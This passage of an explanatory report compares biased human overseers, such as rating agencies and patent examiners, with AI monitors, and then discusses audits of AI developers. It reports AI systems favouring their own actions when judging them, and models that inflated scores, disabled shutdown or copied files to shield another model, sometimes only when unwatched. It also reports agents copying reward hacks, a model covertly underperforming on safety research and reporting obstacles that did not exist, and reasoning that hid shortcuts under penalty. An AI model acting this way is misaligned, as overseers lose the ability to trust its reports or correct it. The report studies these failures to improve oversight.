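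Examiners based more than 50 miles from a bank gave ratings closer to the statistical prediction than nearby examiners did, presumably because they had learned less beyond what was already in the data. A government that replaced local supervisors with distant, stricter ones might lose some of the information that makes examinations useful.

### When the borrower pays for the rating

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but today the borrower usually does. Comparing an agency that charges borrowers with one that charges investors can't show whether who pays affects the ratings, because the two agencies may also differ in their methods, staff and the bonds they rate. Following one agency as it changes who it charges can't show this on its own either, because the economy may have changed at the same time.

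*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) avoids both problems by comparing Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did so in July 1974. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A healthier economy would have raised both agencies' ratings, and a permanent difference in method would have kept S&P's ratings lower.

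S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved a borrower $51,000 a year in interest. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P high fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a better rating. Another change at S&P in 1974 could explain the rise only if it affected those bonds and no others.

Higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting default than those paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. Borrowers may tell an agency more once they have a contract with it, so S&P's earlier ratings may have been low because it knew less. Better information explains the rise more easily for risky bonds, where inside information is most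 valuable, than for bonds with high fees. Both better information and the incentive to earn fees may have raised ratings.

If payment inflated ratings, telling S&P to be stricter would not have solved the problem. Suppose it inflates half its ratings by 0.4 of a category and leaves the others accurate. Lowering every rating by 0.2 would correct the average but leave every rating off by 0.2. In Rogoff's model, a central banker makes one decision for the whole economy, so a stricter banker can offset a lobby that always pushes in the same direction. An overseer who judges many separate cases may favour only the parties that pay, and extra strictness would then also penalise those that don't.

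Changing who pays a rating agency can also merely change whom it favours. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Many investors have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they like risky bonds with good ratings. These investors are the overseen party here, because the ratings determine how strictly the capital rules limit them.

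A larger example now comes from American life insurers, which increasingly buy debt with a private rating, one that the agency shows to investors but doesn't publish. A Columbia Business School study found that these ratings understate risk, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). Private Equity Wire reported that assets with private ratings were about twice as likely to suffer credit losses as assets with similar public ratings. KBRA, a rating agency, replied in *Private Credit* (2026) that the matter is "much ado about nothing".

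In a smaller comparison, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sets standards for state insurance regulators, compared its own staff's ratings of 109 securities with the private ratings those securities later received. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private ratings were 2.74 notches higher on average, 3.01 notches higher at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Insurers presumably sought private ratings for the securities whose ratings were likely to rise most, so the typical gap is probably smaller. The Royal Gazette reports that the NAIC retracted the comparison after the industry objected.

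A stricter rule may even have made things worse. After American regulators revised the capital charges on insurers' bonds, the insurers hit hardest bought more privately rated bonds. Regulators could avoid this by choosing the rating agency themselves or having their own staff check some of the ratings, much as Gujarat did with its auditors.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The prospect of a future job can influence an overseer paid only by the state. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications. The cover sheet of an examiner's decision names the firm, so each side knows who the other is.

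Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within narrow technical fields, so examiners can't pick the good ones from a favourite firm. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them. The 8.5-point estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions with that examiner's other decisions, while allowing for differences between firms.

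An examiner might simply respect a firm, approve its work and later join it. Three further results make this innocent explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also kinder to firms they might have joined. They granted 5 percentage points more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer.
- The favouritism towards future employers was about 16 points in years when private employers were hiring strongly and about 7 points in weak years.
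- Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old university, where graduates often want to work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not.

The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. They received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents than other patents did, and examiners had made firms narrow their claims less before granting the patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this doesn't require a secret agreement, because an examiner may just avoid annoying someone who could soon interview them for a job.

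A higher legal standard for patents would not remove this favouritism. If an examiner grants 65% of ordinary applications and 74% of those from a future employer, a tougher standard might lower the figures to 55% and 64%. The favoured firm would keep its nine-point advantage, and ordinary inventors would lose patents they deserved. The office could instead hide the law firm's name from the examiner, though firms can ask to meet examiners in person, which would reveal it. It could also have a second examiner check a random sample of grants. Supervisors already review examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a formality.

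### SEC lawyers and the firms that hire them

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, often leave for law firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounts and found that about 31% left for private law firms.

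SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher prosecutors. Lawyers whose next firm handled more SEC cases than three-quarters of the others had won 28% more in damages than lawyers whose next firm handled a typical number. They were also 6.8% more likely to have seen the case lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive. This fits Che's argument that the hope of an industry job can make officials tougher.

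Able lawyers may both win more and get better jobs, so deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience. They also found that lawyers who left for other kinds of work had not been unusually tough. A more serious problem is that the study could not detect a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping a case early, because the SEC releases no data on investigations that end without charges. The study also covers only trial lawyers, not the officials who write the rules.

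On this evidence, the overseers were not lenient on average, so a stricter mandate was not needed to offset leniency. Banning them from moving into private practice might even weaken enforcement.

### When future jobs reward toughness

deHaan and colleagues argue that the effect of future jobs depends on what the employer wants to buy. A firm that wants knowledge of the law gives officials a reason to master it and use it, while one that wants influence gives them a reason to make friends. The SEC data contain hints of both. Lawyers bound for specialist firms did worse on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts were probably worth more in those cases.

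It must also matter who can see the overseer's work. An SEC lawsuit is public, so a lawyer who wins heavy damages impresses defence firms across the country. A patent examiner's decision is one of a great many, and the law firm that filed the application may be the only one paying attention, so toughness would annoy that firm without impressing others.

An overseer can be skilful in general but lenient towards one party. Patents from examiners who later joined law firms received 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except for the patents they granted to future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite similar research by Kempf, which found that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated were more accurate overall but gave that company slightly higher ratings. The SEC result is about toughness in general, so it doesn't rule out favours to particular firms. CLS Blue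 Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the merits of the revolving door vary between agencies.

Movement from the private sector into oversight seems to matter less than movement the other way. In *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of executives on the boards of national supervisors had once worked in finance. Their appointments generally made no difference to banks' capital or growth. A bank's share price rose briefly when a former employee joined its supervisor's board. deHaan and colleagues also found no consistent difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not.

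Governments can restrict officials' later jobs instead of banning them. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, studied a rule that limits what American federal officials may do after leaving if their salary exceeds a threshold. Salaries bunch just below the threshold, which suggests that some officials give up pay to avoid the limits. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports their estimate that abolishing the limits would raise leniency by almost 3%. Tightening them would reduce the supply of staff by only 0.14%, although the few people deterred might be the most able.

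Barring patent examiners from applications filed by firms they hope to join would be a narrower restriction that keeps the benefit of outside careers. In March 2026 the patent office told examiners to withdraw from any application in which they had a financial stake, however small, as Bloomberg Law's *Patent Office Issues Guidance on Examiners’ Financial Conflicts* (2026) reported. The guidance covers an examiner who owns shares in the applicant, but not one who hopes for a job at the applicant's law firm.

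## Tests of AI models as monitors

An AI agent can write code, send emails and run programs much faster than people can check what it does, so developers have other AI models, called AI monitors, do much of the checking. A monitor has no salary or career, so a law firm can't tempt it with a job as it might tempt a patent examiner. Its verdicts can still lean towards the system it oversees, and researchers measured several forms of this bias in 2025 and 2026.

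### How a monitor works

A developer gives the monitor a record of what another AI system has done, with instructions on what to look for. The record may contain the system's actions, its finished output, or the reasoning that many models write before they act. The monitor returns a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 10. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the action or sends it to a person. A miss is a harmful action that scores below the threshold, and a false alarm is a harmless one that scores above it.

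Lowering the threshold makes the monitor stricter, so it misses fewer harmful actions but raises more false alarms. If a monitor gives harmful and harmless actions the same scores, no threshold can separate them. Researchers therefore also measure how well the scores distinguish the two, usually as the chance that a random harmful action gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

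Several things can bias an AI monitor much as bribery, capture and pressure bias a person. It may favour output from its own model or a related one, defer to claims that the monitored system repeats or states confidently, or copy other AI systems. Its trainers may also teach it to be lenient because they dislike false alarms.

### Marking its own work

Much of the evidence on self-preference comes from models that grade other models' answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality justified. They also favoured other models from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not, and one small Llama model marked its own answers down.

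Results vary in other comparisons too. In *UDA* (2025), judges' bias on one set of questions ranged from 38% against their own answers to 90% in favour of them. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much smaller differences. A Gemma judge gave a smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8% higher than other judges did, while a Qwen judge gave a related model a win rate 2.8% lower. A developer therefore can't tell whether a judge will be biased for or against its own answers, or those of related models, without testing it.

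Some apparent self-preference is error. A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right answer and choose its own wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, authorship could not explain why it had chosen its own answer.

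In a replication of experiments from four earlier papers, using 16 models, this kind of error accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended requests, the smallest Qwen model had preferred its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and the correction removed the effect entirely. For a Gemma model, the figure fell from 43.5% to 22.9%, so a real bias remained. Most of the models tested are now several generations old.

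Using another company's model as the monitor might remove a monitor's bias towards its own work, but it won't help if the monitor can't judge the task. Some bias may also remain. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behaved like themselves.

### Judging an action after taking it

Coding assistants often review their own changes before a person accepts them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models in this position by asking them to rate the same action in two settings. The action appeared either in a new conversation as something to assess, or earlier in the same conversation as something the model had just done. The models tended to rate it as safer or more correct in the second case.

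In one test, models rated software patches that the researchers could check by running them. When the models rated patches in a new conversation, their ratings separated working patches from broken ones with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When they rated patches they had just written, the score fell to 0.89–0.92, meaning that they rated a broken patch above a working one in roughly one pair in ten. In another test, monitors were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help.

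Telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point. The bias came from where the action appeared in the conversation, and in the coding tests it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Developers can easily overlook this bias because they often test monitors on a fixed collection of other systems' actions. The monitors that scored 0.89 to 0.92 on their own patches scored 0.99 on such a collection, so these tests can overstate how well a monitor judges its own actions.

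The developer can remedy this bias by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. The tasks were short, and Khullar and colleagues say it is unclear how much the bias matters in long, realistic ones.

### Protecting another model

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, put eight models in charge of tasks that could lead to the shutdown of another AI system. In one scenario, the model had to score 20 of the other system's outputs, which the researchers had designed to fail. Nobody asked the models to protect the other system, but all eight sometimes did, by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown setting or copying the other system's files to safety. The highest rate was 99%. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately when humans appeared to be watching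 and inflated the scores when they did not.

The models protected the other system more often when records described it as a cooperative colleague. This resembles capture through repeated favours, but the replication *Peer preservation in LLMs* suggests that loyalty among AI systems is not the cause. When it replaced the other system with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score, the models were about as lenient as they had been towards the AI system. They may avoid giving a score that gets someone removed. The replication covered five models and confirmed the direction of the original effect but not its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points.

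Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected other models more, which matters if a developer uses a small model as the monitor to save money. Two Claude models sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal does less damage than a false score, because the principal knows nobody has done the check.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an incident in which that model was involved. In the incident, which took place in 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated to cheat on cybersecurity tests and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the process. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Checking everything by hand in the time available would have been "completely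 infeasible".

### Deferring to claims and copying peers

The way a case is presented can sway an AI judge. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured longer answers and changed their rankings when the answers came in a different order. These weaknesses start as simple errors, but they give the monitored system a way to influence the judge if it learns, perhaps through training that rewards high scores, to present its work the way the judge prefers.

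OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the models to try to do so. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of copying. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail. Agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to tailor their code to the test.

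Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted. Models differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found an older Claude model copied cheats far more than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

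Agents who read one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents who had not read it. Like the factories in Gujarat, many agents followed the standard that the check enforced and ignored the written one.

In one experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a stricter one could hardly have done better. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's shared record also cheated, although nearly all of them saw it labelled as rejected. Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading while other agents could still see how it worked.

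Missing a cheat did more damage. When an honest teammate warned about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A single error by a monitor can therefore lead to many violations.

These agents did the work rather than judging it, so the results don't show that monitors copy one another. A monitor that can see earlier verdicts might defer to them in the same way, but Vaid did not test this. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

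Agents can also resist cheating. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. A cheat spread quickly, but some agents checked suspicious proofs, warned others and filed complaints. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in the OpenAI incident, the agents that found the others' message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board's influence on them is hard to judge.

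### Training that punishes false alarms

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. It flags 9 of the harmful ones and 90 harmless ones. The person who reads the flags sees 90 false alarms and probably never learns about the harmful action the monitor missed. If training adds a point for each correct flag and subtracts one for each false alarm, this monitor scores −81, while a monitor that never flags anything scores 0. The developer would unintentionally be training the monitor not to flag actions. An industry has a similar effect on a strict regulator when it makes the regulator's job unpleasant.

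The closest evidence concerns models that carry out tasks. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping an agent within its authority and avoiding "laziness". The unreleased Astra 6.1 was less lazy but did not stay within its authority well enough.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra did some work less well without telling anyone. OpenAI's researchers had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then wrote pairs of technically identical coding tasks, one that looked like safety research and one that looked like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist when the task looked like safety research,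 and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the report at length.

Open refusals explain little of this. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, the gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed them, and 4.7 points after it also removed cases where Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. Many of the tasks, such as training models to evade monitors, might well raise such doubts. OpenAI found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

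In one case, Astra dropped some of the test cases from a safety evaluation, which is the kind of work overseers do, without clearly saying why. A monitor that did the same would report fewer problems, and its principal might conclude that there were fewer to find. OpenAI's own monitors did not flag most of the behaviour. It was discovered because researchers complained, including one whose project had stalled for days until they switched to another model.

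Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half. Telling a delegate to be more cautious can therefore make it less useful for oversight if it becomes cautious about the oversight itself. The gap also grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One of the automatic graders used in that stage tended to score quiet withholding higher than either an open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this caused the gap to grow.

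Other models may not have this problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so.

### When punishment hides the evidence

A developer can use a monitor's verdicts to block actions or to penalise the monitored model during training. Penalties can teach the model to avoid violations, or only to avoid whatever the monitor detects.

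Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

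If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large apparent improvement. A fall in revenue from fines can mislead a state in the same way.

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not always be enough. Vaid cites research by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to conceal their intentions even though the penalty applied only to their final actions.

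In Google's run, penalizing what the overseer could see reduced how much it could see afterwards. Rogoff's model doesn't include this drawback of strictness, because a stricter banker handles shocks badly but sees them just as clearly. A lower threshold for flagging creates this danger only when the flags feed back into training, where a stricter monitor applies the penalty more often.

### What a stricter threshold can correct

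Shared bias, influence by the monitored system and plain error can all produce the same number of misses, but a stricter threshold affects each cause differently. Suppose harmless actions score 3 on average, harmful ones score 7, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table uses these invented figures to compare a threshold of 5 with a stricter one of 3.

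| Fault in the monitor | Misses at 5 | False alarms at 5 | Misses at 3 | False alarms at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 9% | under 1% | 50% |
| Shared bias: all scores are 2 points too low | 50% | under 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Shared bias: only harmful actions score 2 points too low | 50% | 9% | 9% | 50% |
| Influence: a third of harmful actions persuade the monitor to give a 0 | 39% | 9% | 34% | 50% |
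| Plain error: scores vary twice as much | 25% | 25% | 9% | 50% |

If the monitor is equally lenient about everything its own model does, the stricter threshold corrects the bias completely. But the threshold must apply only to that model, or the monitor will also flag half of the harmless actions of every other system. If the monitor is lenient only about harmful actions, the stricter threshold prevents most misses but causes many false alarms. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found is closer to the second case, because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

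When a monitor simply makes mistakes, a stricter threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, and a more capable monitor would be a better solution. A stricter threshold helps least against influence, because an action passes at any threshold if the monitor has been persuaded to score it 0. The stricter threshold removes only 5 or 6 of the 39 misses per hundred harmful actions and raises false alarms from 9% to 50%.

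### Where the comparison with bribery fails

A state can outbid a factory that bribes inspectors, but a developer can't outbid anyone when an AI monitor favours its own work, because nobody is paying the monitor to do so. The monitor can also favour its own work without any agreement to collude. Khullar and colleagues point out that their models behaved as though they were colluding, although they were very unlikely to be scheming. A developer could therefore see the effects of collusion even after ruling out deliberate collusion.

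Influence over an AI monitor is also easy to repeat, because whatever sways one copy of a model will probably sway the rest. By contrast, a lobby has to pay each member of Colla De Robertis's committees.

Bias is easier to measure in an AI monitor than in a person, because researchers can show the monitor the same action twice, change only who appears to have taken it, and compare the scores. By contrast, economists could not observe how Arthur Burns would have set interest rates without Nixon's pressure.

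## Proposals for overseeing AI systems and their developers

A developer who has measured how far a monitor's scores are distorted has choices similar to those of a government with corruptible inspectors. The developer can change how strict the monitor is, find a better one or check its work. AI companies need overseers too, and during 2026 lawmakers, critics and the companies themselves argued over who should choose those overseers and how much power they should have.

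### Where to set a monitor's threshold

If an AI system has found ways to make harmful actions look harmless, its developer may want the monitor to flag more actions. Whether that is right depends on how much the monitor can still detect.

This example uses invented figures and standard signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. A monitor gives harmless actions an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average score of D. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so D measures how well the monitor tells the two kinds of action apart. One action in 1,000 is harmful, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

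A score of t is exp(Dt − D²/2) times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, but a miss costs 100 times as much, so a flag is worthwhile when that ratio exceeds 999/100, or 9.99. The best threshold is therefore

D/2 + ln(9.99)/D.

The table shows the results for 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 100.

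| How well the monitor separates the two (D) | Best threshold | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.27 | 23 | 1,170 | 3,490 |
| 2 | 2.15 | 56 | 1,570 | 7,170 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 96 | 250 | 9,900 |
| No monitor | – | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |

If influence lowers D from 3 to 2, the developer should make the monitor slightly stricter, because harmful actions then get lower scores. If D falls further, to 1, the developer should raise the threshold to 2.80, which is laxer than at the start, because flags then carry so little information that most aren't worth the trouble.

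The threshold matters surprisingly little. If D falls to 2 and the developer leaves the threshold at 2.27, the cost is 7,220, compared with 7,170 if the developer adjusts it. Restoring D to 3 would halve the cost. Similarly, reducing the central banker's corruption did far more good than choosing a different banker. But if the developer doesn't notice that D has fallen to 1 and keeps the threshold at 2.27, the cost is 10,140, and the developer would do better with no monitor.

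The advice changes if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 100 times. The monitor should then get stricter each time it gets worse. The best threshold falls from 0.73 when D is 3 to −0.15 when D is 2 and −1.80 when D is 1, at which point the monitor flags 96% of harmless actions. As a monitor loses information, the best threshold moves towards what the developer would do without a monitor. The developer would block every action if a miss were more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise allow every action.

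These figures are based on the assumptions that influence lowers the scores of all harmful actions equally, that it doesn't change the scores of harmless ones, and that every false alarm is equally harmful. But reviewers who see too many false alarms may stop reading alarms carefully, which is a reason to set a laxer threshold. And a system that learns where the threshold is may choose actions that score just below it, in which case no fixed threshold works for long.

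### Improving the monitor instead

Since D matters so much more than the threshold, most design proposals try to raise it. One proposal is to use a monitor from a different company or model family than the system it oversees. Suppose a monitor has a D of 3 on most systems but only 2 on a related one. An unrelated monitor with a D of 2.5 would be the better choice for that system, even though it is weaker in general. To find out which monitor is better, the developer has to measure D on that system's real actions.

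Another proposal is to average the scores of several monitors, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Three monitors with a D of 2 and unrelated errors have a combined D of about 3.5, and at the best threshold they miss 14% of harmful actions, compared with 56% for a single monitor. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, as those of closely related models might, the combined D is only 2.15 and they still miss half of harmful actions.

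People can also review a random sample of the actions the monitor doesn't flag, but so few of these are harmful that the review would find few of them. With D at 2, the monitor leaves about 98,400 actions unflagged, of which 56 are harmful. Someone who reviews 1,000 of them at random has less than an even chance of finding a harmful one. Reviewing 1,000 actions that scored between 1 and the threshold would find about three, but would miss any harmful action that misled the monitor into scoring it below 1. It probably makes sense to do some of both.

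Measuring a monitor takes less effort with planted cases, because the developer already knows which ones are harmful. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a proposal by Chen and co-authors to mix tests with real tasks so that an AI can't tell them apart. If there are enough tests and the AI remembers earlier tasks poorly, then an AI that is misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with its developer's, will either be caught or behave well to avoid detection. The method fails if the AI recognises the tests. Some of the models that protected other AI systems graded accurately when humans appeared to be watching.

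Rewarding monitors for verified findings helps counteract training that punishes false alarms. In the earlier example, a useful monitor scored −81 and lost to one that never flagged anything. If a verified catch earns 100 points instead of one, to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the useful monitor scores 810. But someone has to verify the findings independently, because a monitor that earns points whenever it convinces a reviewer has an incentive to exaggerate. Rewards also do nothing about missed actions that nobody discovers, which is another reason to include planted cases in training.

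### Delegating to an AI whose aims are unknown

Developers who can't tell whether an AI shares their aims can still limit the damage it could do. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, a designer asks an AI which patients need a treatment. The AI is either aligned with the designer or wants to do as much harm as possible. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0.

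Suppose 40% of patients need treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. The designer then gives the AI information that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this honestly, and the payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the AI claims that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This agrees with the known average of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and the payoff is −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer should use the AI only if it is more than 60% likely to be aligned.

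The designer can reduce the danger by giving the AI less information, but this reduces the possible benefit just as much. If 25% of patients need treatment, an attribute that singles out 1% of patients lets the AI cause needless treatment of at most 1%. For groups where the need for treatment is clearly low or clearly high, a designer who weighs the best and worst cases should therefore either trust the AI completely or give it no information. Partial trust can be best where the need is closer to even.

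In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either a perfect ally or a perfect enemy. The designer can't choose one that is somewhat stricter, so Rogoff's question does not arise. The model's closest link is to the commitment problem, since Fudenberg and Liang compare it with one where people restrict their own later spending.

Another of their results could apply to monitors. When few patients need treatment and the designer is moderately worried, the best information can show that a patient definitely needs treatment but can't rule anyone out. A developer could likewise let a suspect monitor's flags add actions to the list that people review, but never let its approval remove one. A disloyal monitor could then waste reviewers' time but couldn't hide anything from them.

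*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly concludes that delegating every kind of decision to an AI requires almost perfect alignment, but that delegating one kind can make sense with moderate misalignment if the AI is more accurate than its principal or can do things the principal can't. A monitor that only looks for leaked passwords therefore needs less trust than one that judges whether a research plan is safe.

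### Audits that the company commissions

AI companies also have a commitment problem. A promise to hold back a dangerous model reassures the public, but once the model is ready, the company gains by using it. In November 2026, Anthropic said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company could check this, because Anthropic is the only source for the original and new dates. The article accepts that the delay was probably real, since Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. But Anthropic still decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead.

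An outside auditor could check such claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a process in which a third party with deep and secure access rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards. AI currently gets less outside scrutiny than food or company accounts, and publishing more information can't fully make up for this because some details must stay confidential.

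Illinois was the first American state to require such audits, in a law known as SB 315. From 2028, each large developer of frontier models, the most capable kind, must hire an independent auditor every year. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the company apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and can presumably choose a different one the next year, a weakness the old arrangement in Gujarat also had.

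The auditor's mandate is also fairly limited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit covers the developer's internal controls for compliance. Neither task requires the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted audit report, though the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

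Two California laws passed in September 2026 require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the independence rules, which bar auditors from, among other things, reviewing their own earlier work or assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past year. The laws don't require audits, but having one can reduce a company's legal liability if its AI does harm. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for audits and to prefer auditors who will pass them.

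Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the laws' sponsors, argued that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. It said California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws.

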